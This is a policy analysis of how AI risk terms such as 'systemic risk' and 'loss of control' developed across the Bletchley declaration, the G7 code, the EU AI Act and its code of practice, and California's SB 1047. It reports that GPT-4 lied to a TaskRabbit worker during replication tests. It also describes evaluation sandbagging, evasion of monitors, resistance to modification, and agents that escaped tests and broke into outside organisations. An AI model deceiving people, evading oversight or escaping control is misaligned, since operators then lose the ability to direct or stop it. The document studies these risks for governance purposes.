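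In exchange, the phrase won broad support. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the declaration, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia. In *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter graded the wording "maybe B+", slightly better than expected, and noted that it stopped short of mentioning AI takeover or human extinction. The commenter was more impressed by the number and importance of the countries. Agreeing was easy, since the declaration obliges nobody to do anything, and Fortune (2023) described it as mostly a snapshot of how governments then understood AI. But it gave the EU drafters a sentence that France, Germany, Italy and the EU itself had already accepted. Milligan and Deutsch report that the EU had also asked for attention to advanced systems and loss of control.

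The phrase has a different role in the recital than in the declaration. In the declaration, misuse and problems of control are the two sources of risk, and cybersecurity and biotechnology are areas where those risks might arise. In the recital, misuse and problems of control are one item in a list that also includes examples of each. Helping someone build a weapon is a form of misuse, and a model that copies itself against its operators' wishes is a problem of control.

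### From company promises to a diplomatic code

The White House commitments were narrower than either autumn text. They applied only to new generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and all other models then released. Companies promised to give the listed risks "significant attention" when red-teaming major public releases. In the same document, the administration promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct".

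The G7 code kept much of the American document's language. The two share 27 consecutive words in the item on cyberattack, and long phrases in the sections on insider threats and on labelling AI-generated content. This link is as well proved as the one between the G7 code and the recital. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a scholarly article, also describes the code as building on existing policies of G7 members.

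G7 negotiators added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure and disinformation to the list. They also changed the item on self-replication from a capability to a risk. The companies had promised to examine "the capacity for models" to copy themselves, which a tester can try to measure. The G7 wrote of "risks from models", which also depend on how likely models are to copy themselves and what harm would follow.

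The G7's new words "or training other models" are broad enough to cover developers' routine use of one model to write or grade training material for another. The fear behind them may be that an AI system could build a more capable successor without human supervision. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a report from the group that had tested GPT-4, raises the possibility of escaped copies that would "possibly train more advanced successors". The G7's list also includes bias and privacy, and companies need only consider it "as appropriate". It is therefore weak support for the claim in ACS's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* that the code is a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does.

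### The tests behind the promises

The White House commitments probably drew on OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI was one of the companies that made the commitments, and its report had covered weapons, cyberattack, interaction with other systems and self-replication four months earlier. However, little of the wording matches, and "vulnerability discovery" is a common security term. Shevlane and colleagues had also listed self-proliferation in May, so that idea could have come from their paper, OpenAI's report or both.

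OpenAI had given early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test for power-seeking. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding traces of its activity.

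In ARC's tests, GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating by itself. OpenAI described the result as preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI also called the risk itself speculative. The White House list kept the name of the risk but left out the negative result and the test's set-up and limits.

The meaning of "copy" changed too. ARC tested whether a program that called a language model over the internet could start more instances of itself. The test did not require GPT-4 to steal or move its own weights, and *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* states that its threshold for autonomous replication does not require this either. The preamble's phrase about models "making copies of themselves" suggests that the models do move their own weights.

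None of the later lists include the best-known episode from the tests. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers helped by supplying the TaskRabbit account and suggesting that GPT-4 hire someone. Even so, a model lying to a person to complete its task is a more concrete warning than "issues of control".

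The preamble also omits a useful detail from the weapons tests. OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same questions and found that it sometimes saved several hours of research. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances. The preamble's phrase "lower barriers to entry" gives the conclusion without the comparison to search engines, a gap it shares with Biden's order.

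OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that GPT-4o still failed all 100 trials on self-replication tasks, though it completed some of the steps. A year after the EU drafters finished their list, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported success on a stricter test, in which the AI system had to copy itself to another machine and start the copy running there.

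## "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of systemic risk, but companies' duties depend on a definition in Article 3 and a classification rule in Article 51. If a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk, its provider (the company responsible for it) must look for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation and respect copyright. The term "systemic risk" comes from financial regulation, where it had a rather different meaning.

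### From banks to platforms

When a bank fails, other banks that have lent it a great deal may fail too, and so may the banks that lent to them. Economists call the danger of such a chain systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) quotes a standard definition from 2003: "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". It traces the term's use in policy to a 1990 report by central bankers on how banks in different countries settle what they owe one another. After the crash of 2008, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board. The board's 2010 founding regulation describes a disruption of the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy".

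By then the term had spread beyond finance. In 2003 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a report on systemic risks that covered natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but not financial markets.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 brought the term into technology law. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess systemic risks. It does not define the term but lists four groups of harm: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence and damage to health and to minors. Here a harm is systemic mainly because of its scale, and no system has to collapse. One illegal post does not qualify, but a recommendation algorithm that shows such posts to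 millions of people might.

The AI Act's definition resembles both predecessors. It requires an impact on the "Union market", much as the 2010 regulation mentions the internal market. It also refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", where the Digital Services Act has "actual or foreseeable negative effects". The Digital Services Act was probably the nearer model, because its wording matches more closely and the same institutions had adopted it only a year before, though the resemblance doesn't prove this.

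### The bargaining of late 2023

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by use, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. That scheme did not suit a model with thousands of possible uses, and the success of ChatGPT made the problem urgent. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes a "near derailment" of the Act and notes that systemic risk entered the text late.

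In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model, including a duty to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. In October, Spain, which chaired the talks among national governments, suggested tiers, with heavier duties for very capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect: Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to self-regulation.

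The Commission then offered a compromise that kept two tiers, replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and named the upper tier after systemic risk. Negotiators agreed to that structure in December. Parliament got binding duties, while the three governments got a code of practice as a way to comply and an upper tier that few European models would reach. "Systemic" was probably easy to agree on because all the institutions had recently accepted the word in the platform law and it did not commit anyone to a view about rogue AI.

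### How the Act sorts models

A risk has to meet three conditions to be systemic under Article 3, the text of which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions*:

- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- it has "a significant impact on the Union market", either through reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to society as a whole, fundamental rights, public security, safety or public health;
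- it can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the developer to the companies that build products on the model, and on to their customers.

The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but sets no minimum for either. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in "the most advanced general-purpose AI ...".

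Article 51 turns these definitions into a procedure, with further steps in Article 52:

1. The provider adds up the computation it used to train the model. If the total exceeds 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. This is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The total includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. Carey puts the number of models above the line in 2025 at about 25.
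2. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will.
3. With the notification, the provider may argue that this model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject the argument.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.
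5. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

For step 4 the Commission uses seven criteria in Annex XIII: the model's number of parameters, training data, computation, kinds of input and output, capability test results, reach among businesses and number of registered end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 businesses in the EU have access to it. The EU's Digital Markets Act uses the same number of business users to help identify dominant platforms. Carey objects that the annex gives no guidance on how to weigh the criteria against each other. The Commission states in an online Q&A that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and that it may change the computing threshold without new legislation.

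Lawyers disagree about how far a provider can contest its model's classification as posing systemic risk. Under Article 51, high-impact capabilities seem to be enough for that classification. Hacker and colleagues think this would cover advanced but harmless models, so they read the Act as also requiring a systemic risk as defined in Article 3. On that reading, a provider could concede that its model is among the most advanced and still argue that it isn't dangerous. The Commission seems stricter, since in its guidelines it expects a provider to show, for example, that the model falls short on certain benchmarks. If Hacker and colleagues are right that the analysis must disregard safeguards, good safeguards would not help the provider under either approach. Biden's order had a similar rule about safeguards.

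### A standard that moves

Under Article 3, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and capabilities are high-impact only because the most advanced models have them. Neither definition identifies a dangerous ability. If the most advanced general-purpose models could only write poems and summarise novels, those would be high-impact capabilities. Carey calls the definition "recursive". It can still be applied, because anyone can look up what the most advanced models do, but it ranks models against each other, so a model's position depends on its competitors.

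Hacker and colleagues argue that if "most advanced" means the best models at any given time, GPT-4o could leave the category a few months after its release as competitors improve, even though the same number of people still rely on it and it can do the same harm. It might even become more dangerous, as its developer moves engineers to newer products and patches it less often. The computing threshold would also lose its purpose, because when a model crossed 10^25 operations and triggered the presumption, its developer could immediately rebut it by pointing to five better models.

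Article 3 gives no date for comparing models, and the Commission's guidelines reject any fixed level of high-impact capabilities. Some prefer to fix the comparison at a reference point, such as the models of August 2024, when the Act entered into force. That would be better policy and would fit a threshold set as a fixed number of operations. Researchers had disagreed over the term "frontier" in much the same way. EU legislators chose to compare models with one another and then used the language of danger to describe the comparison.

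### A biological weapon and a biased hiring tool

Suppose a company trains a chatbot model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and testers find that it can guide a novice through the hard steps of growing a dangerous virus. The presumption applies because of the amount of computation used in training. The harm would be to public health and security, and an epidemic would affect the Union market. The danger can also spread along the value chain, because any product built on the model may give access to the same knowledge.

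The remaining condition is that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Older models can also help a little with biological weapons, so this risk would not qualify if "specific" meant "found nowhere else". Hacker and colleagues conclude that a difference of degree must be enough, since the most advanced models lower the barrier much further. The code of practice supports this reading, since biological weapons are among the four risks that every signatory must assess. A specialised model that only designs proteins would fall outside the category because it is not general-purpose, however dangerous it was. Biden's order, by contrast, had a separate reporting threshold for models trained on biological data.

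Discrimination is a harder case. Suppose that thousands of employers rank applicants with software built on the same model, and the model consistently ranks members of an ethnic minority too low. This infringes a fundamental right and has spread through the value chain as the definition describes. It arguably affects the market too. Hacker and colleagues note that employers pass over qualified people, and that biased credit scoring causes a similar loss by denying loans to good businesses. Still, it is strange that an insult to human dignity must be described as lost productivity to count as a systemic risk.

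Specificity is again the main obstacle, because much simpler software has discriminated against applicants since the 2010s. The research that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Training with human or AI feedback can reduce open bias in large models, but subtler bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They add that people use advanced models more widely and trust them more, and they conclude that discrimination at scale qualifies as a systemic risk. This conclusion is defensible if a difference of degree is enough, but the evidence that advanced models are more biased is far weaker than the evidence that they know more virology. The question would not arise under the Digital Services Act, because its list of systemic risks names non-discrimination.

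A defender of the AI Act can answer that hiring software already falls under separate rules for high-risk AI systems. That answer is less reassuring for now because lawmakers have postponed those rules to December 2, 2027, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### What the critics want changed

Carey thinks that legislators borrowed the term in haste. In finance, systemic risk starts inside the system it threatens, whereas the AI Act also covers harm that a model does to society. Bank supervisors could study the 2008 crash, while Carey described AI's systemic risks in August 2025 as "speculative". Incidents in 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, have weakened that last point. The OECD's 2003 report also shows that the wider meaning was two decades old when the EU adopted it.

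Hacker and colleagues have a better objection to borrowing the term from finance. Research on financial crises concentrates on how institutions interact, but the AI Act's assessments cover one model at a time. Suppose that trading agents from several developers react to the same rumour and all sell at once. They could cause a crash even if none of the underlying models were especially capable. The risk may then not be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, so the classic form of systemic risk could fall outside the Act's definition.

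Carey's larger complaint is that the Act makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law. He compares it with EU fishing rules that set the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned this approach because removing the largest fish left a poorer genetic stock. He thinks the computing threshold has a similar weakness. A model trained with less computation could be dangerous if a company built it into critical infrastructure, and developers can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. He criticises the threshold both for being rigid and for being open to revision, though a rule that is easier to revise is less rigid. For a company planning a training run, the 10^25 threshold is the most certain part of the scheme. Carey's criticism applies better to the definition behind the threshold, which gives the company little idea of which dangers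 to look for.

Providers and other interested parties have supplied much of that missing content. More than a thousand of them took part in drafting the code of practice, and each provider carries out its own risk assessments. Carey worries that developers will favour risks they can measure, and notes that a draft of the code moved fundamental rights to a list of optional topics. The usual defence is that developers know their models best. The final code also limits their discretion by requiring providers that sign it to assess four specified risks and search for others. How reassuring this is depends on whether the Commission can check the results. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff.

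Another gap is between models and the systems, such as apps, that companies build on them. The provider of a model with systemic risk has heavy duties, but a company that builds an app on the model may owe little more than transparency, unless the app counts as high-risk. Carey argues that the danger becomes real in systems, but concedes that extending the duties could overwhelm small companies and spread responsibility across many parties. The code partly closes the gap by making model providers consider how others will use their models, including what tools a model can access.

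The critics also disagree about which harms belong in the category. Hacker and colleagues find the term too centred on catastrophe, and would include hallucinations, environmental damage and discrimination. They report that large American technology companies and people worried about existential risk both pressed for a code focused on extreme dangers. Carey finds the term too diffuse, and thinks that including fundamental rights in it creates more uncertainty than it resolves. He cites a taxonomy with thirteen kinds of systemic risk and fifty contributing factors.

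Both complaints have some basis because they concern different texts. The Act's definition extends to "society as a whole", while the code's compulsory list is short and mostly about catastrophe. Hacker and colleagues propose splitting what Article 3 combines, so that the law could define systemic risk by the harm, whichever model causes it, and then limit the duties to certain providers by computation, release date or company size. This would remove the circularity without burdening small developers, but legislators would have to amend the Act and would still have to decide which harms to include.

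### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can be fined just for giving a misleading answer to a request for information.

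Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on August 24. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Most recipients had not yet been in informal contact with the office.

Incidents involving AI agents soon dominated the agenda. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), the Commission confirmed in September receiving a report from OpenAI about an earlier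 incident, in which thousands of agents had allegedly taken over a German website. On September 11 a Commission spokesperson told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said recalls were possible in extreme cases.

According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a library of code for programmers. It is unclear whether it had to. Article 3 limits "serious incident" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Agents can escape their developer's control and break into a server without causing any of these. The definition also refers to an AI *system*, although the reporting duty falls on the provider of a *model*. Herbosch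 (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the recipients. According to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

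Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The companies' best argument against coverage is that Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". But signatories to the code of practice agree to manage risks and report incidents throughout a model's life. If the exclusion applied to every unreleased model, a provider's duties would begin only after some of the most dangerous experiments were over.

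*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and any changes to safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also called for staff and tools to verify what providers declare about their own models, including how much computation the providers used.

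## "Loss of control" in the EU code of practice

The articles of the EU AI Act do not mention misalignment or loss of control. Recital 110 refers to both ideas but creates no duty. Both terms came into practical use in July 2025, when the Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only models with systemic risk.

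*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for the companies that build such models. Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, had also co-written the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues on dangerous capabilities. Their work on both texts is direct evidence of a link between safety research and the code.

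### Four compulsory risks

Every company that signs the chapter agrees to assess four "specified systemic risks", whatever else it looks for:

- **weapons**: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors";
- **loss of control**: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
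- **cyber offence**: enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- **harmful manipulation**: helping someone carry out the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", whether the targets are whole populations or a few people with important decisions to make.

The entries on weapons and cyberattack stay close to recital 110, although "significantly" is new and raises the threshold. The entry on control changed far more. It replaces the recital's "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" with three things that people can do to a model they control, each of which an evaluator can test. For instance, the evaluator can tell an AI agent to stop halfway through a job and see whether it does. The word "reliably" also matters, because operators can't count on a model that ignores the instruction in three trials out of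 a hundred.

The definition does not require a motive or deception, so unlike the control clause in Biden's order, it covers an AI agent that openly deletes a hospital's records.

Samwald and colleagues then write that loss of control "may emerge from" causes including misalignment "with human intent or values", self-replication, deception, "resistance to goal modification" and power-seeking. Adding "or values" fills a gap in the Bletchley phrase, which mentioned only intent.

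### Capabilities and "propensities"

An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk. Fourteen are capabilities, including evading human oversight, automating AI research and detecting when the model is being evaluated. Ten are "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. Shevlane and colleagues had already distinguished between capabilities and propensities.

The propensities include misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values. The example given for values is "disregard for fundamental rights", which at least points a lawyer to the EU's Charter. Another entry reads "'goal-pursuing', harmful resistance to goal modification, or 'power-seeking'". The code itself puts "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, presumably to avoid claiming that a model wants anything. The entry covers only "harmful" resistance, so a model could refuse a thief's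 attempt to retrain it without falling under the entry. The definition of loss of control omits the word "harmful", and the chapter does not explain why.

The glossary defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces "false beliefs in others". An evaluator therefore doesn't have to prove scheming, a word that the chapter never uses. But the definition also covers a chatbot that keeps misstating the dose of a medicine, which few people would call deceit. The glossary's own example is a model that detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately does badly, which is closer to what worries researchers. Signatories agree to design their tests to minimise this behaviour.

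None of these tendencies is a violation in itself. A company may release a somewhat misaligned model if it can justify the risk as acceptable. It must also give the AI Office a description of how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow and their order of priority. An official can compare the model's conduct with that document, which makes "human intent" somewhat more concrete, although the intent is the developer's rather than the user's or the public's.

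### From six risks to four

The first draft, from November 2024, listed six main risks. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists the four kept in the final version, plus large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. In that draft, loss of control meant an inability to control "powerful autonomous" models, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The final wording uses neither adjective, so it does not exclude weak models.

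By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to four risks, and automated AI research and discrimination were no longer on it. The final text still mentions automated AI research as a capability and as a possible cause of loss of control. It includes non-discrimination only as one of many examples under five broad headings, where companies must look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) sets these headings beside the four compulsory risks. A company has to assess discrimination fully only if it first concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

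The drafters also gave up on numerical performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said not to expect any in the final version, and emphasized reporting more.

Hugging Face objected to the short list of four risks in its comments on the third draft. *EU AI Act*, as the comments are titled, describes cyber offence as "by far the most concrete" of the four and warns that the selection would exclude smaller developers and researchers. Hugging Face wanted companies to focus on immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead. Samwald and colleagues took the other side. They invoked the precautionary principle to argue that where data are too poor for a full assessment, companies should take current trends in research and adoption into account. Events have since supported their view, especially the break-in at Hugging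 Face by two OpenAI models. The concern about small developers is separate, and the code only partly addresses it, by simplifying reporting for small firms.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a civil society group, supported duties that apply to models. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared them to safety standards for car engines, which save regulators from having to certify every car built around the same engine. The comparison fits the risk from a model's knowledge of weapons better than the risk of discrimination, which depends more on how an employer uses the product.

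### Why companies follow a voluntary code

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Providers can show compliance by following a code that the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents national governments, consider adequate. Both have approved this code.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what a company gains by signing the code. The Commission will focus on whether the company follows the code, and may reduce a fine in light of commitments the company has carried out. A company that doesn't sign can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. It must also prove compliance by other means, for instance with a "gap analysis" that compares its measures with the code's, so the code serves as a standard even for companies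 that reject it. Mätzler writes that by August 2026 the AI Office expected providers to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters another way.

Signing and following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The guidelines also describe the code as temporary. European technical standards are due to replace it, and a company that meets those standards will have a legal presumption of compliance, which the code does not provide.

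Euronews (2025) reported on August 1 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The number of signatories is a poor measure of support for the safety chapter, because many of the smaller ones have no model to which it applies. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

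Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The language about misalignment and power-seeking in that chapter did not stop xAI from signing it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that xAI must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

### From definition to test

Signatories write a "framework" that explains how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, they must define their own measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If a risk is unacceptable, they agree not to proceed until they have reduced it and assessed it again.

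In May 2026 OpenAI published a summary of its framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its compliance document under Californian law. It repeats the code's definition of loss of control almost word for word but lists fewer causes. OpenAI kept misalignment and deception, mentioned self-improvement twice, and left out self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification. Leaving out resistance is odd, because a model that resists modification is a clear example of a model that people can't reliably modify.

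OpenAI's three tiers combine skill with stealth:

| Tier | Skill | Stealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long projects | Reliably evades many kinds of evaluation, including monitors that read its written reasoning |
| 3 | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects | Monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion of control or rule it out |

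The code defines loss of control by what people can no longer do, whereas these tiers measure what a model could do if it tried to escape control. Samwald and colleagues allow this, requiring tiers to rest on capabilities and making propensities optional. The choice is reasonable because a scheming model would hide its tendencies during a test, but the long list of propensities may then have little influence on whether a company releases a model. The third tier rightly puts the burden on the developer, which must assume the worst if it cannot tell whether a model has fooled it.

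xAI did test a tendency. Its risk framework of August 2025 relied on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The company would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases. That limit is easy to check, but people can hardly be said to direct a model reliably if it lies to them 45% of the time.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for an imaginary developer. One of its sample tiers for cyberattack begins when a model succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are less exact, distinguishing "basic" from "nuanced" situational awareness without a number for either. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

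OpenAI's summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The company argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That may be true, but the code lets companies replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four, which include harmful manipulation. OpenAI must give the AI Office its full framework, unredacted. Unless that document contains the missing tiers, the company has departed from the code.

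### Who decided, and who can enforce it

The experts finished their chapter in nine months, according to their statement on a site run by the Future of Life Institute, while the Act took more than three years. The Commission can also have the code revised without reopening the Act, which is an advantage because the tests in this field keep changing.

The drawback is that the European Parliament never voted on the list. Its members approved a definition of systemic risk that covers fundamental rights. Appointed experts then made loss of control a compulsory risk and discrimination an optional one. Outside participants could comment, and national governments had a say through the AI Board, but no elected representative had to defend that choice in a recorded vote. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, recommended the code to the companies it is supposed to constrain, calling it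 "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the office enforces definitions partly set by the providers. Companies decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and she says that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That is slightly too strong for signatories, who must justify to the AI Office why they went ahead and keep a record of key decisions, but the public gets at most a summary. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

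The Commission cannot fine a company just for departing from the code. It would have to prove a breach of the Act, and a company that had defined its risk tiers vaguely could reply that Article 55 doesn't mention tiers. Officials would probably then cite the code as evidence of what a proper assessment looks like. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) already interprets one of the code's commitments by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, much as a lawyer would interpret a statute.

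Incident reporting shows how far more detailed wording can extend companies' duties without a change in the Act. Signatories to the code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention such breaches, and the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. The Commission's guidelines nonetheless treat these breaches as reportable under the Act, whether or not a company signed the code. Meta could fairly cite this as going beyond the Act's text, but only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the Commission is right.

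## From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm" in California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature on February 7, 2024, while EU institutions were completing the AI Act, which addressed many of the same dangers. The bill would have placed safety duties on companies that train very large AI models and let the state's attorney general enforce them in court. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions, the last of which reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September. He vetoed it, so its definitions never took effect. But the drafts and committee papers record in unusual detail how legislators decided what a developer should have to prove about a model.

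AI safety organisations openly supported SB 1047. The bill had three sponsors, the Californian term for outside groups that promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with a letter in which employees of AI companies warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". It listed alignment research groups such as Redwood Research among the supporters, along with a large service workers' union. However, the definitions in the bill the Legislature passed mention neither loss of control nor alignment.

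The main wording changed as follows:

| 2024 version | Danger to assess | Advance finding of safety | What the developer had to show or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | "hazardous capability" | "positive safety determination", which developers had to consider before training | "reasonably exclude the possibility" of the capability |
| April 16 | "hazardous capability" | "limited duty exemption", which developers could seek if they wished | "reasonably exclude the possibility" |
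| June 5 | "hazardous capability" | "limited duty exemption" | "provide reasonable assurance" |
| Committee amendments, June 18 | Unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm" | None | "reasonable assurance" |
| Final text, August | Unreasonable risk of "causing or materially enabling a critical harm" | None | "reasonable care" |

### From what a model can do to what may happen

The February draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), focused on what models could do. A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable one of several listed harms, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This comparison provided a baseline, which Biden's executive order had not done. A chatbot that repeated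 instructions from a library book would not have a hazardous capability. The definition also included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring them out.

The February draft also used "critical harm", but defined it only by reference to the harms listed under "hazardous capability". In June the privacy committee removed "hazardous capability" and rewrote the duties around the risk that a model would cause or enable a critical harm. The change was also substantive, although the committee described it as a simplification.

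One effect of the change from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm" was to give safeguards more weight. A model can explain how to make a nerve agent equally well whether its owner locks it in a laboratory or releases it to the public, but releasing it makes a poisoning more likely. Biden's order had classified models without regard to their safeguards. Under the February draft, safeguards could help a developer satisfy its safety protocol, but they could not qualify the model for a finding that it was safe. The final text told developers to take safeguards into account in their testing "as appropriate".

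Adding the word "causing" also made the definition easier to apply to a model that acts on its own. The February definition covered a model's capability "to be used to enable" harm, which describes a terrorist using a chatbot better than an AI agent that attacks without being told to.

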